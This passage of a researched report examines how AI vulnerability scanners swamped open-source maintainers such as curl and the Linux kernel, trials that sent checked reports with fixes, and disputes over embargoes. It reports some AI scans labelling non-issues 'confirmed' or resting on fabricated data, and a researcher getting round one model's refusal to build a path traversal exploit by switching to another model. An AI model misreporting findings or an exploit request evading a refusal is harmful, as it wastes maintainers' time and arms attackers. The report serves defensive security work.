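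At the time, curl paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in anything that looked plausible. The project ended this bug bounty on 1 February 2026. It also left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, but returned on 1 March without offering rewards. Reports fell sharply in February. Stenberg wasn't sure how much of the drop came from ending the rewards and how much from people not knowing where to send reports.

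Then the reports came back, and this time most were accurate. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, since the kernel team noticed it within weeks of curl's maintainers. The end of curl's bounty may also have helped, because people were no longer paid for reports that were guesses.

Vulnerability reports kept arriving faster through the year. In May, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reported more than one submission a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In July, the project refused all vulnerability reports, except from customers with support contracts, so that its maintainers could rest. About ten reports arrived each day around one weekend in October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

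Ten reports a day seems to have been a spike. In his weekly email of 14 November 2026, Stenberg counted more than 50 since 20 October, when curl announced that it would handle less serious flaws in public. That is about two a day. The total may include a large batch from Anthropic that month, and without it the rate would be lower.

Stenberg's posts and emails also give the outcomes of several batches:

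| Batch | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| One week in December 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Mythos scan, May | 5 | 1 |
| Security engineer working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The April and June figures come from Stenberg's weekly emails of 11 April and 12 June 2026. Together the five batches contain 88 reports and nine vulnerabilities, or about one in ten. These are only the batches Stenberg happened to describe, and the average for 2026 was higher than the 11% in the last row.

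Most of the rest were real bugs but not vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 36 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities in the November batch were "just bugs", three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong. That one recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner also listed 23 ordinary bugs separately from the claimed vulnerabilities. About 43% of ordinary reports earlier in the year had been just bugs.

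Stenberg says the scanner's reports were high quality but "way too eager" to claim vulnerabilities. He adds that curl had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Some of the 36 might have received a CVE in 2025, so a falling confirmation rate doesn't necessarily mean the reports got worse.

Duplicates are harder to quantify. In his slides, Stenberg attributes them to several people running the same tools, and he warns people who report bugs that the team may already have seen their finding seven times. The best available figure comes from the kernel's Mythos batch, where 21 of the 79 findings were duplicates or already fixed.

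The number of real vulnerabilities also rose. In May curl had 12 waiting for its next release, already a record with half of the release cycle left, and by June it had 18. It fixed 22 in version 8.23.0, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), and had 18 more waiting by mid-November. All but one were of low or medium severity. The exception, a flaw in 8.23.0, could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it, but only under very unusual conditions. When Stenberg wrote in May, curl had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023.

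### Why assessing a report costs more than fixing the bug

A maintainer can sometimes reject an invented report by finding that a function it names isn't in the code. A good report passes that check and includes a script that reproduces the bug, but the maintainer still has to decide whether an attacker could trigger it against a real user. That depends on how people use the software, what its documentation warns against and what an attacker controls. Stenberg finds AI very good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging this context.

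According to his slides, each report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick, but the team also has to work out when the bug first appeared, write a detailed advisory and discuss everything with the reporter.

Experienced people can get the judgement wrong at first. In April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then withdrew it as just a bug, according to his weekly email of 18 April 2026. Several team members spent hours assessing the five findings in the May scan. Mythos had labelled all five "confirmed", but three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

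A dispute over one minor bug shows that the work of handling a report can continue long after the bug is fixed. curl checks that a website's security certificate matches the site's name, but it did this incorrectly for names that begin with a dot. Such names are illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would need unusual control over the victim's machine or network to exploit the bug. The team fixed it on 8 December 2025, added tests and decided that it didn't deserve a CVE. The reporter disagreed and appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, and agreed with curl on 24 June.

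The appeals process also keeps maintainers from dropping minor flaws, because if curl refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, somebody else can assign one. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, adds that the reports are usually correct, so ignoring them would leave users exposed. Some maintainers also sell support for curl and owe their customers secure releases.

Stenberg's slides include a calculation of the imbalance by Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. The result depends on the 30-minute estimate, which is more than enough for a finding that someone can dismiss at a glance but far too short for the kind of report that takes curl's team a day.

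AI can do some of the sorting as well. Alsawaf's triage cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE. But kernel developers had already accepted and fixed those bugs, which makes them easier to assess than a stranger's claim. The triage also needed several rounds of checking, because earlier rounds had wrongly rated two flaws as ways to gain root. In his slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman puts the error rate of the best models at one in four.

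Confirming a minor flaw creates work outside the project too. Billions of copies of curl are in use, so every CVE prompts security teams around the world to check and update theirs. Stenberg therefore tries not to issue one for a problem that could never hurt a user.

### What the surveys asked

The Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and many other open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents estimated about a quarter of incoming code changes, on average, to be "low quality or AI-generated". In projects with more than 50 contributors, the average was close to a third. Maintainers of these large projects named burnout as their top worry about AI-assisted work, while maintainers of smaller projects named code quality.

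This result supports the complaints from Kicinski and Stoakes, but it is weak evidence about vulnerability reports because the question was about code changes. It also puts AI-written patches and bad patches in one category, which therefore includes good patches written with AI and bad ones written by hand. Respondents would have trouble separating the two anyway, since about one in five contributors never mention that they used AI.

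Survey respondents who use AI also estimated that they write code in about half the time and finish reviews over 40% faster, though about one in five developers said AI slows them down on the most complex tasks. Three in four maintainers use AI to help check submissions. A maintainer who saves time on each review can still spend more time reviewing overall if the number of reviews rises enough.

In a survey for a separate Linux Foundation report on AI and software security, 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects said how concerned they were about each threat on a list and how prepared they felt for it. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 83% were concerned about the extra maintenance that comes with a high volume of updates, 44% felt prepared for it and 43% were already dealing with it.

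These people mostly receive fixes, so their answers describe the patching work that comes after a maintainer publishes a release. When asked why fixes wait, 28% cited the risk of breaking something and 22% cited a lack of time. Having a model write patches faster solves neither problem. AI-found flaws are also only one source of updates. In the same survey, 60% said that AI coding tools had increased the amount of outside software their code depends on, and each added component brings its own updates.

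Abby Kearns, who wrote the article, runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors, and recommends getting components from a vetted source. This is a reason to treat the article's emphasis with some care, though the percentages come from the Linux Foundation's researchers.

Six authors writing for the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, make a broader argument, summarised by Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. They say AI has made it easy to write and submit code, but a trusted person still has to decide what enters the official version. They accept that the quality of submissions may improve as models do, but argue that more good submissions still mean more reviewing. The experience of curl in 2026 supports this.

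They also note that figures on AI's effects across open source are hard to collect because each project governs itself, and they warn that money is scarce and unevenly spread. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. These totals don't show how much reaches the people who review code.

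### What projects gain

Maintainers who complain about the load also say the findings make their software better. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) credits AI scanning tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg was unimpressed by Mythos itself, which had found one minor vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs, and thought the excitement about it was mainly marketing. But he considers AI tools in general far better than traditional code analysers and advises other projects to use them before attackers do.

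The best example is the serious flaw in curl 8.23.0, which a researcher at Anthropic reported on 15 September through the company's OSS Scanner. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and moved the release forward by two weeks. A month later, curl signed up for regular scans. Stenberg knew the scans would add to his workload, but reasoned that somebody else would otherwise find and report the same flaws.

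The kernel has benefited in less obvious ways. Maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and all of the code for ISDN, an obsolete telephone technology, which together had dozens of CVEs. Deleting unneeded code takes less work than repairing it and prevents further reports about it. Kernel developers also use Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes before they go in. In a test on 1,000 known bugs that human reviewers had missed, it caught just over half, as judged by another AI model. It has also flagged about 5,000 possible bugs in surrounding code, which are recorded in a database that nobody has time to maintain.

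Everyone who runs curl gains from a fix, but the burden of the work behind it still falls on a handful of maintainers.

### The hours nobody counted

The kernel project counts CVEs and patches, and curl counts reports and outcomes, but neither records how long people spent on them. Stenberg's own account comes closest. He wrote that he normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, though no one counts his hours, and that in May he was working more than ever and his wife had voiced concern about it for the first time. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded by October. These accounts are credible, but they don't show how much of the extra work came from false reports and how much from real flaws.

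The total depends heavily on the missing figure, the time each report takes. Stenberg's "hours to days" fits both two hours and a full working day. At two hours each, ten reports take 20 hours, or just under three hours for each of the seven people on curl's security team. If each report takes a full working day, ten take 80 hours, and the team has only 56 working hours in a day even if all seven do nothing else.

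The records also don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. The kernel's CVE table doesn't record how people found each bug, and reporters don't always disclose their tools. The timing and the maintainers' own accounts make AI the most likely explanation for most of the increase, but no one can say what percentage it caused. The surveys don't help much, since respondents gave estimates at a time when complaints about AI slop were common.

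The kernel and curl are also not typical projects. Both are famous, attract many researchers and have leaders who write publicly about their work. A small project may get far fewer reports, or it may get a few dozen with only one person to read them. If that person stops reading them, the project's published vulnerability count stays at zero.

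## Trials of sending maintainers checked reports and fixes

The usual answer to maintainers' complaints is that whoever runs the model should confirm that each flaw is real, remove duplicates and write a tested fix before contacting a project. OpenAI, Microsoft and several industry groups tried versions of this in 2026. They mostly counted reports and fixes, though, and hardly anyone measured whether maintainers ended up with less work.

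### What happened to OpenAI's findings

OpenAI had sent kernel developers 304 critical Linux findings by the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, but it is unclear how many fixes the developers accepted for them. The 61 fixes that had reached the main kernel code by the end of OpenAI's study don't answer this, because other people had probably found those flaws independently. A section heading in the study reads "Maintainers are moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities", but this is OpenAI's own view of the maintainers. InternetUA also reports the 304 findings but quotes no kernel developer.

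OpenAI's pipeline had drafted 948 patches, but the company had sent maintainers far fewer findings. Part of the gap arose because 360 of the flaws were already known and didn't need a new report. OpenAI may also have held findings back to avoid overwhelming the maintainers, or its staff may not have finished checking them, in which case OpenAI was short of reviewers too.

OpenAI also sent Mozilla proposed fixes for the Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla has begun shipping updates, but InternetUA doesn't say how many of the 81 flaws it has fixed or whether its engineers used OpenAI's patches.

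Mozilla is better placed than most projects to use such help. It pays engineers and releases Firefox itself, and most copies of the browser update automatically. A Linux kernel fix, by contrast, has to go through the maintainer of that part of the code, then the stable branches, and then each Linux distributor.

### What 304 reports could cost

If kernel developers needed 2 to 16 hours to assess each of the 304 reports, the total would be 608 to 4,864 hours, or between 15 weeks and more than two years of full-time work for one person. The assumed time per report roughly fits the "hours to days" that Stenberg gives for curl. The kernel has many developers to share the load, so this estimate only illustrates the scale of the work, but it is useful for comparing the kinds of help a sender can give.

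Christopher Robinson, chief security architect of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), estimated in The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. At that rate, about 91 of the 304 reports would be duplicates. If OpenAI removed them before sending anything, developers would save 182 to 1,456 hours. Developers would save nothing if they had to assess each report fully before recognising it as a duplicate. OpenAI may already have left out flaws it knew were under discussion, in which case fewer duplicates remain.

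Now suppose that writing and testing a fix takes a developer four hours, while reviewing a patch that someone else has tested takes one.

| What developers do | Hours, if assessing a report takes 2 | Hours, if it takes 16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assess all 304 reports | 608 | 4,864 |
| Assess the 213 that aren't duplicates | 426 | 3,408 |
| Assess 213 and write the fixes | 1,278 | 4,260 |
| Assess 213 and review supplied patches | 639 | 3,621 |

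The supplied patches save 639 hours in both columns. That halves the work when assessment is quick, but cuts it by only 15% when assessment is slow. curl is closer to the slow case, because its team usually finds the fix easy once it has confirmed the problem. For a project like that, good evidence that an attacker could trigger the flaw helps more than a patch. A bad patch adds work, because a developer may spend an hour or more discovering that it is wrong and still need four hours to write a new one.

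### The MDASH pilot

Microsoft and GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, ran the trial with the most complete figures. They used MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities with more than 100 specialised AI agents. According to InfoQ (2026), separate agents scan the code, debate the findings, validate them, remove duplicates and attempt exploits.

Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the first scan, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix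 for each real problem before anyone contacted the maintainers.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one raw finding in 20 reached a maintainer. The filtering removed duplicates as well as false alarms, but the drop is still striking next to Microsoft's earlier results. MDASH had found all 21 flaws planted in a practice driver with no false alarms, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. It had also found 96% of the past flaws in one Windows component and all of those in another. However, a system can find every known flaw and still raise many false alarms, and iTnews notes that Microsoft didn't publish how many candidates it had sifted to find 16 Windows CVEs.

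The researchers spent an average of about two days checking each project. That is roughly an hour per report if one person did the checking, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked on every project. Microsoft could spare the time in either case, but seven hours is a lot for a volunteer.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes. 商傳媒 doesn't say what happened to the other 44 reports. Maintainers may have rejected some, and others were probably still waiting. Without the number of rejections, we can't tell from the pilot how accurate the checked reports were.

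The maintainers' comments were favourable, but they didn't all identify the same problem. The maintainers of Netty, a networking library, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. The maintainers of ImageMagick, which processes images, used to need 30 minutes to an hour to understand a report before they could start on a fix, and they said the checked reports made this much more efficient. At the old rate, reading 99 reports across the six projects would take 50 to 99 hours, but nobody published the new rate.

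No one has described a comparison group for the pilot. All six projects had received money from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so they may have been better prepared than most and more inclined to speak well of a GitHub trial. Microsoft also announced a new security model, MAI Cyber 2, along with the results. A more convincing trial would randomly assign projects to receive either ordinary AI reports or checked reports with fixes, then record the hours each project spent on them.

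The closest thing to a comparison is separate work with MDASH on the Linux kernel, described in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). FORGE Lab sent 59 reports to kernel developers, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gained root. About 64% of the reports led to a fix, assuming one fix per report. The 79 kernel vulnerabilities that Mythos supposedly found led to ten fixes, or 13%.

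The two batches came from different models and may have covered different parts of the kernel, so checking can't account for the whole gap. But it probably accounts for a good part of it, because the Mythos batch included crashes without explanations and reports based on fabricated data, which a competent person would have caught before sending.

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI had started its own programme in June. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes it as a partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers review every finding before a maintainer sees it. According to OpenNET, the later Linux search was part of the same programme.

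Each collaboration starts with the maintainers, who may want help with testing or release tools more than another list of bugs. The engineers then reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation and reassess its severity. The documentation check would have ruled out three of the five findings in curl's May Mythos scan. The engineers also write patches to suit the project's preferences, and the maintainers decide what to accept and when to disclose it.

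Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the first phase. HackerOne and Calif, the firm behind the PHP2Shell exploit, agreed to help with triage and disclosure. Participating projects receive ChatGPT Pro and credits for OpenAI's API, and some also get its code-scanning product, Codex Security. OpenAI does not state a budget or headcount.

OpenAI's reported results are also vague. By 22 June, the engineers had worked on 19 projects, identified "hundreds" of security issues and merged "dozens" of patches. Many issues were still in private disclosure. These figures could mean 90 patches for 200 issues or 24 patches for 900. OpenAI does not report rejections, hours saved by maintainers or a comparison group.

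The programme left some projects with tools they can keep using. In less than a day, engineers working with GPT-5.5 Cyber built a laboratory for fuzzing (feeding a program huge amounts of unusual input to see what breaks). Trail of Bits estimated that building one would normally take at least several weeks. Another tool uses old CVEs, which are publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, to search a project's code for similar mistakes. These tools could help a project catch flaws before anyone else reports them, but someone has to keep the tools running and read their output.

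curl was one of the first participants, and its records offer a partial check from the receiving end. The June batch of 22 reports from a security engineer working with OpenAI, with its one confirmed vulnerability, was probably part of Patch the Planet, given the timing. If so, expert review still left curl's team to work out that 21 reports weren't vulnerabilities, although the engineer may not have presented all of them as security problems.

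### The coalitions

Larger groups were forming at the same time. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts at least five industry projects announced within about two months, besides a US government programme:

| Initiative | Led by | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard | Mid-June |
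| OSERA | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector | June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | End of June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July |
| Gold Eagle | US government | July |

The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault that its security inbox was by then receiving roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine.

Lightwell has by far the largest known funding, $5 billion. That is about 17 times the Linux Foundation's 2024 income, though IBM will presumably spend it over several years. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, described Lightwell's mission as serving the company's enterprise customers where the versions of open-source packages they use are at risk. The volunteers who maintain the original projects aren't the customers, so the $5 billion isn't all for them, but they will benefit if Red Hat sends its fixes back to them.

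Chainguard sells secured versions of open-source software. Its security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because frontier models let them find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. Castro has a commercial reason to emphasise this, but it is to be expected when flaws become easier to find but not to fix. Athena's best-known result is a six-hour run with Mythos in which it validated more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most of them would let an outsider run code without logging in. That is alarming for the project, but the result doesn't show how long the fixes will take.

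Gold Eagle is meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports and to coordinate patches for open-source software and critical infrastructure. The Treasury, the Department of Defense and CISA should all take part. A shared intake could reduce duplicate reports if most finders used it. Without one, the coalitions could create more duplicates by running the same few models on the same popular projects.

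### Why a supplied patch still needs review

A model might fix the flaw in Tidylog, the invented program that checks who owns a file and then writes to it, by checking the owner again just before the write. The original exploit would then fail because its timing is off, and all of Tidylog's tests would pass. But a shorter gap would remain between the second check and the write, and an attacker who tried a few thousand times might well hit it.

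A better patch would open the file once, check the owner of the opened file, and write to that same file, so that a swap has no effect. A patch that refuses links altogether might also block the attack, but it would break Tidylog for people who use links to keep their logs on another disk. A maintainer knows whether such users exist, but a model may not be able to infer this from the code alone.

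Mierczuk and colleagues found patches with the first kind of mistake when they tested two earlier models. A maintainer therefore has to understand the flaw well enough to judge the patch, which is much of the work of writing one.

Patches can also duplicate each other. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* describes a developer who left an AI coding agent running on two small projects during a cruise. The agent kept resubmitting changes because nobody had merged the earlier ones, and the developer came home to more than 120 proposed changes, only about five of them distinct. The agent had found real issues, but none of its fixes was quite right. This was an extreme case, with no filtering, but it shows why attaching a patch to every report isn't enough.

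Maintainers usually have questions, too. According to *Security bugs* in the Linux kernel documentation, the security team almost always needs more information than the first report contains. It may abandon a report if the person who sent it isn't available to explain the flaw and test versions, settings or patches. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Robinson said that many people submitting reports now lack the basic knowledge to answer such questions. The engineers in the Microsoft and OpenAI programmes can answer them, which may help a maintainer as much as the patch itself.

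### From an accepted fix to a protected machine

Of the 55 fixes in the MDASH pilot, 41 weren't in a release by 15 November, so users were still exposed to those flaws. Attackers could read any fixes already in public code, but some or all of the 41 may have been private, since GitHub lets maintainers prepare security fixes in a private copy of a project. The 14 released fixes are a better measure than all 55 of how many flaws users could protect themselves against.

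A project may publish a fix but leave it out of the version people use. Most projects keep a main branch, where developers work on the next version, and separate branches for the versions they still support. Developers usually fix a flaw on the main branch first and then backport the fix, or copy it to the other branches. If Tidylog's maintainer fixes the file swap in the unfinished version 3 but forgets to backport the fix to version 2, every server running version 2 stays vulnerable, and attackers can use the fix on the main branch to find the flaw.

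Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, has been searching for such cases. In a podcast interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says that he found them in many well-known projects and that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The description of the change often cited the security advisory, which made the most serious cases easy to find. By his own count, his automated scan has produced results "in the thousands", though some may be harmless or already on their way to a release.

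Nisimi blames the way projects are run more than carelessness. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so backporting remains partly manual. Small teams tend to spend their time on features, and some set up a label that should trigger a backport but then forget to use it. A model can help both defenders and attackers find missing backports, but somebody still has to adapt each fix to the older code and test it there.

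OpenAI's Linux patches face this problem on a large scale. A flaw that has been in the kernel for years may exist in several supported versions whose code has since diverged, so one accepted patch may need to be adapted for each. Distributors then have to ship the fixes, and administrators have to install them.

Catching a flaw before it reaches a release avoids most of this. OpenAI reported in June that its researchers had found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and that three were only days old when Google fixed them. Those three probably never reached most users, and Google would have had few older versions to repair.

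In one case, a released fix seems to have broken exploits that people already had. OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox with GPT-5.5 during a safety evaluation, and Mozilla patched it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams or individuals registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the patch. Nobody demonstrated a working Firefox exploit at the contest. This account comes from OpenAI, and the contestants may have had other reasons to withdraw, but the withdrawals suggest that several of them had been relying on the same flaw.

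## The dispute over secrecy and restricted access

Coordinated disclosure withholds knowledge of a flaw from attackers until a fix is ready, and restricted access withholds a capable model from them until defenders have had time to use it. Both work only as long as attackers can't get the same knowledge or capability elsewhere. Security experts argued about this for much of 2026, mostly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, so most of what they wrote concerns AI tools in general.

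### Do outside reports still deserve special treatment?

Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, used to lead the security team of the programming language Go. Valsorda taught new members that they were free to ignore an ordinary bug report but had to answer a vulnerability report quickly, investigate it and credit the sender. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, describes this as a trade that has stopped making sense:

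- Maintainers gave reporters special attention in return for a rare insight and for silence while they prepared a fix.
- Language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and anyone can run them.
- Maintainers can therefore get the insight themselves, and a reporter's silence doesn't keep it from attackers, who have models too.
- The scarce work is now deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't do that for the project.
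- So maintainers owe a vulnerability report no more than they owe any other bug report.

Valsorda wants maintainers to spend their time on triage, fast fixes and prevention instead of answering reports, and to run models on their own code. Days earlier, Valsorda had said curl was going too far by refusing reports for a month, but could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

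The weakest step in this argument is the claim that anyone can run the models. Valsorda conceded in a footnote that this was only "sort of" true in June, and predicted that open models would catch up within one to three months. Models still differed a great deal after June. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 Linux flaws in July. Even if all of them were on GPT-6 Cyber's later list of 948, a Sol user would have had only about 18% of that list. But Irregular found that the older GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities that Sol found, so models may agree more on the worst flaws than on the rest.

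The differences are larger for exploits. Anthropic asked two of its models to exploit flaws that the older one, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

A small project can usually afford a first scan, but not the work of sorting the findings. OpenAI's Linux run cost about 43 cents for each of the 2.8 million lines its agents selected, while the scan in Contrast Security's calculation cost less than a fiftieth of a cent per line. For a project of 20,000 lines, that would be about $8,600 at OpenAI's rate and $3.50 at the lower one. The more expensive run included reproducing the flaws and building exploits, while the cheaper one left thousands of findings for people to sort.

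Outside reports also vary more than Valsorda's argument allows. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Craig-Wood wrote that rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About 75% contained something that needed attention. Most of the 59 kernel reports from Microsoft's researchers also led to fixes. Valsorda makes an exception for reporters whom a project already trusts, and this exception may matter more than the rule. Projects could still reasonably answer Microsoft's team promptly and let a stranger's report wait.

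A project could test the argument on its own records. It would take the flaws that outsiders reported over six months, run an affordable model on the code from before the fixes, and measure how many of the flaws the model finds and how long people need to separate them from the false alarms. If the model finds 90% of them with a few hours of sorting, the project loses little by treating reports as ordinary bugs. If it finds 20%, ignoring outside reports would leave most of the flaws unfixed.

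### Can a hint give the flaw away?

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, thinks secrecy fails for a different reason. Open-source developers often discuss and test a fix in public before they release it, and an AI agent may be able to work out the flaw from that discussion.

The example was a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker get files from outside the folders a web server is meant to share. The attacker requests an address containing "../", which means "go up one folder", and writes the characters as percent codes so that the server's checks miss them. Willison reports that Madhavapeddy's website received such requests about ten minutes after the developers shared a patch. The flaw was probably the one that prompted *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026), a security release of an OCaml web library that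 added a function for cleaning up paths and credited Madhavapeddy.

Madhavapeddy also tried to find the exploit as an attacker would, and an agent found it with only a rough idea of the flaw. Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

If agents can do this routinely, an embargo stops protecting users as soon as the first hint of the vulnerability becomes public. Madhavapeddy had considered a release within a week or two reasonable, and the OCaml security team usually allows 90 days for an embargo. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy concluded that patching and release need to be faster.

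The ten-minute figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because automated scanners constantly try path traversal on websites without any hint, so the requests may have been a coincidence. Comparing their number with that from the days before the patch would help show whether they were. The experiment with DeepSeek is better evidence, but it covers one flaw, and Madhavapeddy knew that the hint was true. An attacker who follows every rumour would waste time on false ones. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, generalises that a "mere rumor" is enough, but one case can't establish that.

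Valsorda and Madhavapeddy both doubt embargoes, but their reasons weaken each other. A hint adds little if attackers' models find the same flaws anyway. If a hint makes a big difference, the flaw was hard to find without it, so secrecy was worthwhile until the hint got out.

An experiment could test Madhavapeddy's claim about hints against Valsorda's argument. Researchers would give an agent the code from before 100 known flaws were fixed, with a true hint, a false hint or no hint. If a true hint raised the success rate from 10% to 80%, Madhavapeddy would be right about hints, and projects should prepare their fixes in private. If the rate was already 70% without a hint, Valsorda's argument would be stronger. The runs with false hints would show how much effort attackers waste on rumours.

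### What secrecy still buys

The PHP2Shell flaws are a useful test because researchers found them with a publicly available model. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), the security firm Wiz found the first PHP vulnerability on 19 August using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and an in-house tool. Within two days, Wiz confirmed that an outsider could run code on sites built with Drupal and WordPress. It reported the problem on 24 August, and PHP released the fix 58 days later.

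Calif had worked out an attack earlier in August, also with Sol, so two teams reached similar results within weeks of each other, as Valsorda would expect. Yet the first clearly successful attacks came only after the fix. Some earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, but widespread use of such a serious flaw would have been hard to miss. Secrecy seems to have given PHP about two extra months.

The 58-day embargo failed only on its last night, when exploits leaked (Willison, 2026). That is a fairly good result for an embargo of that length, though much of the panic came from that night.

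PHP also shows why faster fixes aren't always possible, since rushing such a large change could have broken many websites. Large fixes need to stay secret the longest but also involve more people who might leak.

How long an embargo should last depends on how quickly other people find the same flaw. If an attacker has a 10% chance each month of finding it independently, a 90-day embargo has about a 73% chance of ending before that happens. At 40% a month, that chance falls to 22%, but a one-week embargo would still have an 89% chance. If AI raises the monthly rate, it makes sense to shorten embargoes for most flaws rather than abolish them. curl's policy of handling less serious flaws in public is a partial step toward shorter embargoes.

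Projects could estimate the monthly chance that someone else will find an embargoed flaw by recording how often a second person reports one. The count would miss attackers, who don't file reports, but a rise would be a clear warning.

### How often two searches find the same flaw

For Linux, the overlap with other people's findings ranged from 27% in the kernel's Mythos batch to 38% in OpenAI's search. These figures measure slightly different things, and none compares two models on the same code with the same budget. They also exclude anything attackers found but didn't disclose.

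When defenders and attackers find mostly the same flaws, long embargoes are less useful, but the head start that restricted access gives defenders is very valuable. Suppose defenders find 100 flaws in a program and attackers find 80. If 72 are the same, fixing everything the defenders found leaves the attackers with eight. If only eight are the same, the attackers still have 72, so the head start helps much less, although secrecy works well.

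The same comparison gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. If 40 flaws appear on both lists, the defenders found half of the attackers' 80. If they also found about half of all the flaws, the program has around 200. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. With AI the estimate is probably too low, because similar models tend to find and miss the same flaws.

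### The case for giving defenders strong tools first

OpenAI set out its reasons for restricted access in August, when it released GPT-5.6 Cyber. Its argument has roughly four steps:

- Attackers will use AI at growing speed and scale, whatever OpenAI does.
- The same abilities let defenders find and fix flaws first.
- Checks on identity and use can keep most attackers out.
- OpenAI should therefore give vetted defenders its strongest tools before attackers have similar ones.

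OpenAI acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour, but thought the benefits justified them. One early customer, Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6 Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, but the claim is plausible given the test results.

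The argument also depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers catch up, and the evidence is weakest on this point. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in a similar way under Project Glasswing. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported that more than 1,500 of the critical bugs had been confirmed and almost 100 patched, or less than 7%. The share patched was about 6% for the Linux flaws at the end of OpenAI's study. Both are early counts that would have risen later, but they suggest that the head start mostly produces a list of flaws that still need fixing.

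*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) repeated the mistaken claim that the Linux flaws had all been patched, so some readers will have got a better impression.

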